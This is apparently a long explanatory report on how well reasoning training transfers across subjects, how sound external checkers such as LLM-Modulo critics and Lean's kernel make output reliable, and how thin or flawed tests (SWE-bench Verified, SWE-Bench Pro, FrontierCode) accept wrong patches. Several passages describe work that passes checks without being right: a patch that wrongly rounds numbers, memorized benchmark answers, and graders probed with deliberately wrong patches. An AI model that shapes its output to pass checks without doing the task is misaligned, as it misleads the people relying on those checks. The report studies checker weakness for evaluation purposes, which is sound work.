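*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 tests. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points on subjects the models had practised and fell by an average of 3.2 points on other subjects. Three models that each lost more than 20 points account for the negative average, but the median change was also a loss, of 2.5 points.

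Models trained on maths, code or both gained 11.1 points on maths tests and 5.8 on code tests, but lost 0.3 on tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. Hu and colleagues think skills carry over between maths and code because both involve precise, step-by-step reasoning, while the other subjects need more background knowledge and judgement.

They also ran a controlled experiment, training each copy of a small model on 40,000 problems from a single area. Maths practice raised the model's maths accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered its accuracy elsewhere by 1.8. A Llama model given maths practice gained 6.5 points in maths and 1.4 elsewhere. Practice on knowledge-heavy questions made the first model better at maths but worse at knowledge-heavy tests. A simple account of transfer between areas doesn't easily explain that drop, since the model had practised that kind of question directly.

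Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. One finance model's accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical test, fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. The answer to each question is yes, no or maybe, so random guessing should get about a third right. The model was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form, so these scores are weak evidence about its medical knowledge.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B on about 47,000 maths problems. One learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The other learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating worked solutions from a larger model.

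| Average score | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for the second figure in the last column, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.)

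Imitation taught the model maths but weakened simpler skills, while reinforcement learning improved all three groups. Huan and colleagues attribute this to how much each method changed the model. Reinforcement learning works on answers the model already produces, so it needs only small adjustments. When they asked for a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 14 words or word fragments in the reply. Imitation had changed 158, many of them typical of maths solutions, such as "Hmm" and "Wait".

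The different starting models may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Huan's model had only been pretrained, so it was bad at giving answers in the expected form. Its score on a test of conversational questions rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, which accounts for more than half of the gain in the table's last row. Hu's models could already follow instructions, so their scores had less room to rise and more room to fall.

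Other research shows a similar split. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) lists several studies in which practice on maths, code or games improved other kinds of reasoning, but reports that performance collapsed on harder, unfamiliar problems in its own artificial tasks. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that models trained to think only on checkable tasks did poorly in ordinary conversation. Training models to think about ordinary requests, with another model supplying the reward, raised chat scores by 3 to 7 points over the usual preference-based training.

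Li and colleagues also tested how much good thinking helps on general questions, by having one size of Qwen3 model do the thinking and another write the answer. In maths, replacing the smallest model's thinking with the largest model's raised accuracy by 13 to 18 points, and it hardly mattered which model wrote the answer. On general requests both mattered, with better thinking adding 7 to 11 points and a better answering model adding 11 to 15. The comparison can't isolate the effect of practice on maths, because larger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways.

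All of these experiments used small open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Leading companies train bigger models on a much wider mixture of tasks, which could make skills carry over better. Hu and colleagues found no sign that skills carried over better in larger models, but all the models they could compare were small.

Most of the tests also had answer keys, even those on law and medicine. They show how well practice carries over to a different subject, which is easier to measure than how well it carries over to work that nobody can mark reliably. The claim that it carries over weakly to such work is still mostly an extrapolation.

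### Scores on paid work

If failures on open-ended work are permanent, scores on such work should stay low as models improve. The Remote Labor Index tests this with 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, human evaluators compare each AI submission with a paid professional's version. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

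The best agent scored 2.5% when the test launched. About eight months later, in July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (16.1% according to The Decoder). Better software around the models may explain some of the increase. These scores predate Fable 5.2.

A sixfold rise in eight months suggests that models can improve at work that programs can't grade. But scores started so low that, even after the rise, Fable 5 fell short on about five projects in six.

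Freelance projects are easier to judge than some other work, however, because each comes with a client's brief and evaluators have a finished example for comparison. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this test and two others, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job, which includes deciding what to work on and finding out what the client really wants.

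The argument that failures will persist is therefore weakest for work that people can compare fairly easily, even if no program can. Developers can turn people's judgements into references, rubrics or preferences and use those to train models. The argument is much stronger for choosing a research direction or a company's strategy, where experts disagree and results take years. Models may improve there too, but developers will have trouble rewarding the improvement, and users will have trouble noticing when models haven't improved.

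### Two forecasts

People who follow AI closely still disagree about how long such weaknesses will last. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he writes that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

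Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a longer timeline. Erdil saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation.

Progress in mathematics is better evidence for Patel's forecast about AI research than for his forecast about every field. Much of AI research is code, and computers can score many of its experiments within hours or days. In some other fields, the only real test of the work is what happens years later. Mathematics would be a good guide to that work only if skills carried over much better than they have in small models, or if developers had rewards that don't depend on waiting for the result.

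## How does a sound external checker make output reliable?

Better rewards only make good answers more likely, so a guarantee has to come from a sound checker used as a filter.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed combining a language model with a set of critics that review each plan it writes. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, built such a system and tested it on planning and scheduling requests. One request was for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach on a budget of $1,400. The system works like this:

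1. A program combines the request with data on flights, accommodation, restaurants and attractions, and adds an example of the required format.
2. The language model writes an itinerary.
3. A format critic checks that software can read the itinerary. If it can't, the system skips to step 6.
4. Constraint critics check the contents, such as the total cost.
5. If every critic accepts the itinerary, the system returns it and stops.
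6. Otherwise, a controller merges the criticisms into a new prompt, along with the original request and the rejected itinerary. The system then goes back to step 2.
7. After ten rounds without an accepted itinerary, the system gives up.

GPT-4o-mini's first itinerary for Myrtle Beach failed at step 4. It broke the accommodation's minimum-stay rule, and the breakfast for day 3 was invalid or missing from the data. The next prompt contained a list of both problems and a request for a corrected itinerary.

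Each critic can be simple. For trips around Europe, one critic checked that each stay was the requested length, another that flights connected the cities in the planned order, and a third that the traveller would be in the right city for each event.

Kambhampati and colleagues have experts in each domain write these critics once, with a language model's help. The end user fills any gaps in the specification once per problem. No person reviews the drafts in between, partly because that would take too long and partly because someone who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

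Gundawar and colleagues used the checking code that came with their tests. They also had GPT-4-Turbo write critics from a description of each critic's purpose and the data available to it. After small fixes, the generated critics worked as well as the supplied code.

The design separates hard constraints, such as a budget, from soft ones, such as style or personal taste. The critics that check hard constraints have to be sound, so they are ordinary programs or simulators, while a language model can check the soft ones. The system may return a plan once all the hard critics accept it, so the guarantee covers only the hard constraints. The traveller going to Lisbon would be guaranteed the right dates and price, but not an enjoyable week.

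### What retries can achieve

With a sound and complete checker, the loop returns an answer unless all k tries fail. If the model solves the task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the loop's chance of success is therefore the same as pass@k:

chance of success within k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 10% chance of being correct, ten tries will produce a correct answer about 65% of the time, and the other 35% of the time the user gets no answer. Reaching 95% would take 29 tries. If the chance per try is 1%, it would take 299. If the chance is zero, no number of tries will help, because the checker can only reject the model's wrong answers, which leaves the user with no answer.

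The formula also assumes that the checker is complete, meaning that it accepts every right answer. If the checker rejects a share r of right answers at random, each try succeeds with probability p(1 − r) instead of p. Gundawar and colleagues found that the checker in a calendar scheduling test accepted only one stored meeting time for each problem, although some problems had several valid times. They rewrote it to accept any valid time.

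Real tries are rarely independent, and tasks differ in difficulty. The next table compares the formula with results from Gundawar and colleagues and from *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's o1-preview. The models are now very old, but the pattern is still informative.

| Task | Model | First try | Tries allowed | Formula predicts | Actual result |
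|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner (US itineraries) | GPT-4o | 8.3% | 10 | 58% | 23.9% |
| Travel Planner | o1-preview | 10% | 10 | 65% | 65% |
| Trip planning (European cities) | GPT-4o | 3.4% | 10 | 29% | 40% |
| Trip planning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.4% | 10 | 99% | 47% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes around a grid) | o1-preview | 12.7% | 7 | 61% | 43.6% |
| Hard Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | o1-preview | 23.6% | 7 | 85% | 98.2% |

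When tasks differ in difficulty, retries solve fewer of them than the formula predicts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is 10%, but ten tries will solve only about 45% of the tasks, not 65%, because retries on the impossible half always fail. Something similar probably happened to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 39.4% of the trips in the first round but gained fewer than eight percentage points from nine more.

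Useful criticism raises the success rate above what retrying alone would achieve. If GPT-4o's later tries at trip planning had been no better than its first, ten tries would have solved at most 29% of the trips on average, however much the trips varied in difficulty. It solved 40%, so the later tries must have been better. Gundawar and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable word each time, so repeating the same prompt would have produced much the same itinerary. Any gain therefore had to come from changing the prompt.

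On calendar scheduling, telling GPT-4o-mini why a time didn't work was consistently more effective than telling it only that the time didn't work. Giving it just the first criticism worked about as well as giving it all of them. Asking for several candidates in each round raised the model's score from 61.6% to 87.4%. On Travel Planner, the researchers also tried deleting options that the critics had ruled out, such as a studio with a seven-night minimum for a five-night stay. GPT-4o's score rose from 21.1% to 36.1% in that experiment.

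The loop helped little on the hardest tasks, where p is close to zero. GPT-4o solved none of the 200 ten-city trip-planning problems at first and 6 with the loop. GPT-4o-mini solved none with or without it.

Without the loop, GPT-4o produced 15 valid itineraries and 165 faulty ones for 180 Travel Planner requests, and the user couldn't tell which were valid. With the loop, it produced 43 valid itineraries. That is still only 23.9%, but the system reported failure on the other 137 requests instead of returning faulty itineraries.

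### What the guarantee costs

In the o1 study, one hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o. Retrying made o1-preview much more expensive, but it also produced more valid plans. On hard Blocksworld, the total cost rose from $52 to $139 while the number of valid plans rose from 26 to 108, so the cost per valid plan fell from $2.00 to $1.29. The cost per valid plan rose from about $6 to $8.50 on Sokoban and from about $16 to $17 on ten-city trips.

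A cheap model with a checker can also beat a better model without one. On calendar scheduling, o1-mini alone solved 94% of the problems for $2.70. GPT-4o-mini, looping with a checker for up to 50 rounds, solved 97% for $2.48, and every answer it returned had passed the check.

Some problems don't need a language model at all. Fast Downward, a classical planning program, searches systematically for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It solved all 600 of the study's smaller Blocksworld problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each on a personal computer. o1-preview solved 97.8% and took 40 seconds on average.

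Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a classical planner can be vastly more efficient on problems it can handle. But they argue that many real problems don't fit the formal language a planner requires, while LLM-Modulo can use separate critics that each check one aspect of a plan. They compare this to NASA mission planning, in which people and programs each approve a plan from their own point of view. Their argument seems right for a request that mixes budgets, opening hours and personal preferences, but it is a weak argument for using a language model to stack blocks.

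Unlike retries, a classical planner can also prove that no plan exists, by searching every possibility. When an LLM-Modulo system gives up, the task may be impossible, or the model may just have failed to find the answer. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, and it recognised only 27 of them as impossible. For 54 it wrote out a complete plan, which had to be wrong. A sound checker would reject all 54 plans, but that wouldn't establish that the problems were impossible.

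### The claim that language models can't plan

Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves, and presented LLM-Modulo as a remedy. They reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. Models did far worse when the researchers disguised a familiar problem by changing the names of its objects and actions. Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of ordinary Blocksworld problems but none of the disguised ones. Since the names don't affect the logic, they concluded that models were probably recalling plans similar to ones they had seen. Checking also helped much less on disguised problems. Within 15 rounds, GPT-4 reached 82% on the ordinary version but only about 10% on the disguised one.

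They also doubted on more theoretical grounds that a language model could be doing principled reasoning, because it uses a fixed amount of computation on each word, however hard the question. That argument is weaker now because reasoning models can write thousands of words before they answer, and so use more computation on harder problems. Kambhampati's own group found the first big improvement just months later, when o1-preview solved 52.8% of the disguised problems.

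Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) overturned the claim in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some involved up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models received a formal description of each task, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls, but no tools. Three classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

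GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for Scorpion Maidu, the best of the planners. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, GPT-5's total fell to 152, but Gemini's only to 231.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
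| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total** | **234** | **245** | **231** |

Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) even without their names, so memories of similar problems might have helped it there. But it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognised, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

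Performance varied widely by domain, which the totals don't show. Gemini solved every Spanner task but only about a third of the Rovers and Sokoban tasks. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini. Using Gemini in the four domains where it beat Scorpion Maidu, and Scorpion Maidu in the other four, would have solved 279. The planners ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds, while the models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

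Corrêa and colleagues asked only for a plan that works. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and classical planners are still far better at it.

### Why better planners still need checking

Kambhampati and colleagues' case for external checking does not depend on their claim that language models can't plan, which was wrong, or at least is no longer true. Gemini produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and nothing about the model guarantees that any given plan is valid. Corrêa and colleagues therefore passed every plan through VAL, the same checking program that Kambhampati's group had used with GPT-4.

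VAL works from a formal description that lists, for each action, the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. Suppose that a truck in Paris has to deliver a package to London. VAL starts with the initial situation and goes through the plan one action at a time:

- **Load the package.** The truck and the package must be in the same city. They are both in Paris, so VAL records that the package is now on the truck.
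- **Drive to London.** The truck must be in Paris, and the description must list a connection from Paris to London. VAL then records that the truck is in London.
- **Unload the package.** The package must be on the truck. VAL records that it is now in London, then confirms that this is the goal.

If any condition is false, VAL rejects the plan. It checks long plans the same way, including a 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 wrote for a lift, where a person could easily overlook one bad step. But VAL can't confirm that a plan is the shortest possible, because that would mean ruling out every shorter one.

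As models improve, the checker will have fewer bad plans to reject. But even a model that was right 99.9% of the time would get a thousand plans in a million wrong. A company might reasonably skip the check for low-stakes work, though checking plans takes little compute compared with generating them.

### Checking an agent as it works

LLM-Modulo assumes that a failed attempt does no harm. It can discard a bad itinerary, but when an agent wrongly refunds a customer, the money has already moved by the time a checker examines the agent's final report.

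*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a project that includes Kambhampati, adapts the method to check a model while it is still reasoning. At regular intervals, the software starts a separate copy of the model to read the reasoning so far and extract the facts the checkers need, such as a customer's current data plan. Each checker decides whether the work satisfies a rule, breaks it or doesn't yet contain enough information to tell.

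If the work breaks a rule, the software deletes everything after the point it checked, adds an explanation of the error and lets the model continue. The checkers run alongside the model, so they hardly slow down a run without errors. But the software holds any action that would change records until the checks are complete. After five failed corrections, the system returns "No solution".

On simulated telecom support tasks, this raised the completion rate of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, from 32% to 87%. Nobody retrained the model, so it seems to have had much of the necessary ability already.

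The checkers come from a company's written policy. In one version of the system, a leading model translates the policy into formal rules in Lean, writes a checker for each rule, and proves that the checker is sound and complete for that rule. People then need to review only the formal rules. The proof doesn't cover the facts that the model extracts, so the system could still apply a proven checker to the wrong data plan.

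### How Lean checks a proof

Proofs are the strongest case for external checking, because a program can check every step of a proof even if nobody trusts its author. For example, a program can check a proof that, for whole numbers, if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c. In one instance of this theorem, 3 divides 6 and 6 divides 24, so 3 divides 24.

To prove in Lean that a divides b, someone must supply a whole number m and a proof that b = a × m. For this theorem, we already have m with b = a × m, and n with c = b × n. We need a number that gives c when multiplied by a, and m × n works:

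c = b × n = (a × m) × n = a × (m × n)

Lean checks that the first equality is what we assumed, that the second replaces b with something equal to it, and that the third follows from a theorem about regrouping multiplications that it has already checked. If we offered m + n instead, Lean would reject the proof. Research proofs work the same way but have far more steps.

The part of Lean that makes this decision is a small program called the kernel. Most users don't write every step of a proof themselves but use tactics, which are programs that construct pieces of it automatically. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic can't make the system unsound, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. Similarly, a language model can guess, misstate theorems or write thousands of bad proofs without making the accepted proofs less reliable, if the kernel rejects the bad ones.

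The guarantee depends on a few other things:

- **The axioms.** These are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most modern mathematics in Lean uses the same three, and Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem.
- **Gaps.** An author can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", and Lean will carry on as if it were proved. But it records the gap as an extra axiom, so anyone can find it.
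- **The kernel.** It could contain a bug, so people have written other kernels in different programming languages. An error would have to get past all of them.
- **Tampering.** A malicious file could change how Lean reads the theorem. For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator as its "gold standard".

Lean is much less convenient as a complete checker, because it rejects a correct proof in ordinary mathematical English until the proof is translated into Lean with every step included. Translation used to be slow work for experts, but language models now do most of it.

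### The machine-checked proofs of 2026

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents proved that a fluid obeying those equations can reach infinite speed in finite time. The company gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem, so some tried to prove that fluids always behave smoothly and others tried to prove that they don't. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and shared useful ideas between groups. Once the agents had a proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it.

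Work on this one problem produced about 130 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that models write. An OpenAI researcher estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. The formal checking took 17 hours, a small addition to that effort, and gave mathematicians confidence in the result on the day OpenAI announced it.

A proof can pass this kind of check even if people find it almost unreadable. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI to prove a related result about frictionless fluids, and had a Lean-verified proof by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first model-produced version the most horrendous proof he had ever read. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observed that mathematicians were now using Lean to claim theorems before writing an understandable explanation. Buckmaster held back one result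 because Lean hadn't verified it yet.

Some proofs are too long for anyone to read. In August 2026, Claude began to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, according to Anthropic (2026). Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take well over a year, but two independent checkers accepted it.

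The proof that settled the invariant subspace problem is only five pages long, but the problem's history shows why a formal check is valuable. An operator is a rule that turns each vector into a vector while preserving addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. On a complex space with two or more, but finitely many, dimensions, every operator has an invariant line. The problem was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

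Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts how two respected mathematicians, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen, announced in 2013 that the answer to the invariant subspace problem was yes. Within days someone found a gap in their proof, and they withdrew it. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had solved an earlier version of the problem, posted a paper that also argued the answer was yes, but other mathematicians never confirmed it. In November 2026, an internal Claude model proved that the answer is no. It constructed an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace, as a limit of operators built from larger and larger finite blocks.

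Anthropic published the proof on 2 December with a Lean version, and outsiders repeated the check within days. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on ℓ²* (2026) describes how its auditors rebuilt the proof from the source files and ran it through three separately written kernels, all of which accepted it. The proof had no gaps and used only the three standard axioms.

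The auditors also tested whether the check could fail. When they deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false, Lean rejected the proof. When they withheld one of the three axioms, a second kernel rejected it. They also expanded the definitions in the Lean statement to confirm that it was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had known since the 1980s that the answer was no for some of the more general Banach spaces, so a proof about those spaces would have passed the same kernels without establishing anything new.

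## How can wrong output pass the check?

Few kinds of work have a checker as strict as Lean's kernel. Programmers mostly rely on tests, which run a program on some inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. How much this matters depends on how often the model produces wrong answers and how often the checker accepts them.

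### What acceptance is worth

Suppose a model is right with probability p. The checker accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so f is its false acceptance rate. A complete checker has t = 1 and a sound one has f = 0. Of all the model's answers, a share pt is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

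P(right, given accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and only 5% of wrong ones sounds respectable. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, these are the results for 1,000 answers from four models:

| How often the model is right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 5 | 99% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
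| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

The same check protects least where the model is weakest. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Here that ratio is 18, whichever model wrote the answer. If the model is right 10% of the time, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 2 to 1. If it is right 1% of the time, they rise from 1 to 99 to 2 to 11. For 95% of the accepted answers from this weaker model to be right, the checker could accept no more than about one in every 2,000 wrong answers.

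This is a problem with jagged models because people most want a checker for tasks beyond the frontier, where p is low. They also seldom know p for a given task, and a high average score doesn't help much if the model almost always fails that task.

Rejecting right answers also makes the accepted answers less reliable. If t fell from 0.9 to 0.45 and f stayed at 0.05, the share of accepted answers that are right would drop from 67% to 50% for the 10% model, because the check would accept half as many right answers and the same number of wrong ones.

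### What retries add

Retrying is safe if the checker never accepts a wrong answer, since the user gets either a right answer or none. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, more retries still yield more accepted answers, but when the tries are independent, an answer accepted on the fiftieth try is exactly as likely to be right as one accepted on the first.

With a single try, the 1% model gives the user a wrong answer about 5% of the time and usually gives no answer at all. If the system keeps trying up to fifty times, the user gets an answer in 95% of cases and a wrong answer in about 80% of cases.

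Retries do even worse when tasks differ in difficulty. The model passes the easy tasks in the first few tries, so the tasks that need many tries are mostly ones it is weak on. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan modelled this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), using figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They counted 58% of the exercises as easy for the model. It solved the easy exercises 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

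With those figures, a program accepted on the first try is correct 84% of the time, falling to 58% on the second try and 42% on the third. With a single try, the check accepts a correct program for 56% of exercises, a wrong one for 11%, and none for the rest. With unlimited tries, it accepts a correct program for 72% and a wrong one for 28%, so the extra tries add slightly more wrong programs than correct ones.

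Stroebl and colleagues also ran the experiment on real programs. They collected at least 200 attempts at each HumanEval exercise from a range of models, and 50 at each exercise in MBPP, a similar set. They counted a program as accepted if it passed the original tests, and as correct if it also passed a much larger set of hidden tests. In one exercise, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also rounded them down to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained no decimals.

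The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For some models, accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so unlimited retries could not make those models as accurate as one try by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the exercises less well and so write more fragile programs. They may be right, but the acceptance formula predicts the same pattern even if every model's mistakes are equally easy to catch.

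The researchers then weighed the harm from wrong programs against the benefit of right ones. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama models in the comparison, even with free computing. If errors do enough harm, the best number of tries is zero. But the share of wrong programs climbed much more slowly for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

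All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the exercises are now too easy. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model passed the tests for all 164 HumanEval exercises with one attempt at each, but warns that most exercises have only three to five tests. The formula still applies to newer models because people now give them harder work, which they often get wrong.

### Tests that cover too little

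SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark closer to real work, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a report of a bug or missing feature and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Tests that the model can't see then check whether the patch solves the problem and whether the rest of the program still works.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four people who maintain three of those projects reviewed 296 AI patches, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, or accepted into their code. Without knowing which patches came from AI, they decided whether they would merge each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the AI merge rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

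After that adjustment, the merge rate was still an average of 24 percentage points below the test score. METR's figures imply that about 56% of the AI patches passed the tests and about 32% were good enough to merge. If every unmergeable patch counts as wrong, the tests had a false acceptance rate of about 35%, seven times the rate in the first example.

The reviewers rejected some of those patches only because their style fell below a maintainer's standard, but others left the problem unsolved or broke other code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also found some evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the leading model at each date.

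OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of two other faults. Some tests rejected correct patches, and models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description didn't mention, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

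METR found much less of this. When maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only 1 of 27 problems. But the sample is small, and OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are more likely.

Contamination helped some models pass the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. A memorized patch may work well, so contamination does little harm when the tests are used to filter out bad patches, but it makes the score an unreliable measure of skill.

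OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew that advice too. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was tests too thin to catch incomplete work, while AI agents judged this to be the main fault in only 4.1%. Agents may therefore be least useful for finding tests that let wrong work pass.

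### Stricter graders

FrontierCode, a test by the coding company Cognition, sets a higher standard, which is whether a project's maintainer would merge the patch. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The grading adds several checks to the usual hidden tests:

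- The grader runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A test that passes both before and after the repair hasn't detected the fault.
- It limits which files and how many lines the patch may change.
- A language model adjusts the hidden tests to fit the names in the patch, so that a correct patch doesn't fail as it did in the get_annotation case.
- A language model also compares the code with the maintainers' written standards.

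Each task's author then tests the grader for the errors behind f and t, which are accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. The author first acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately wrong patch, then writes an unusual but correct patch to see whether it fails.

Tests of a program's current output can't catch a mistake that only shows up when someone later changes the code. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, it sent only the first line through the function and printed the others directly. The warnings look the same on screen for now, but if someone later redirects them, the first line of each long message will be separated from the rest.

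Lu and colleagues at Cognition report that their benchmark, FrontierCode, has 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro by the company's own count. They describe this figure in one place as covering wrong patches accepted, and in another as covering both those and correct patches rejected. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tests, is labelled "Not enough info". Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers, which also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro.

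Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the criteria stricter and the tasks larger, and every model's score fell:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The six models scored within 8 points of each other on the old version, but their scores span 22 points on the new one. The stricter criteria may have caught poor work that passed under the old ones. But the reference solutions also have 89% more lines of code, so the scores don't show whether the wider spread comes from stricter grading or harder tasks.

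In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and one that passes them all can still lose marks for lesser faults, so the score is not the percentage of patches fit to merge. At least 49.1% of its patches must have met every essential criterion, and the true share is probably higher.

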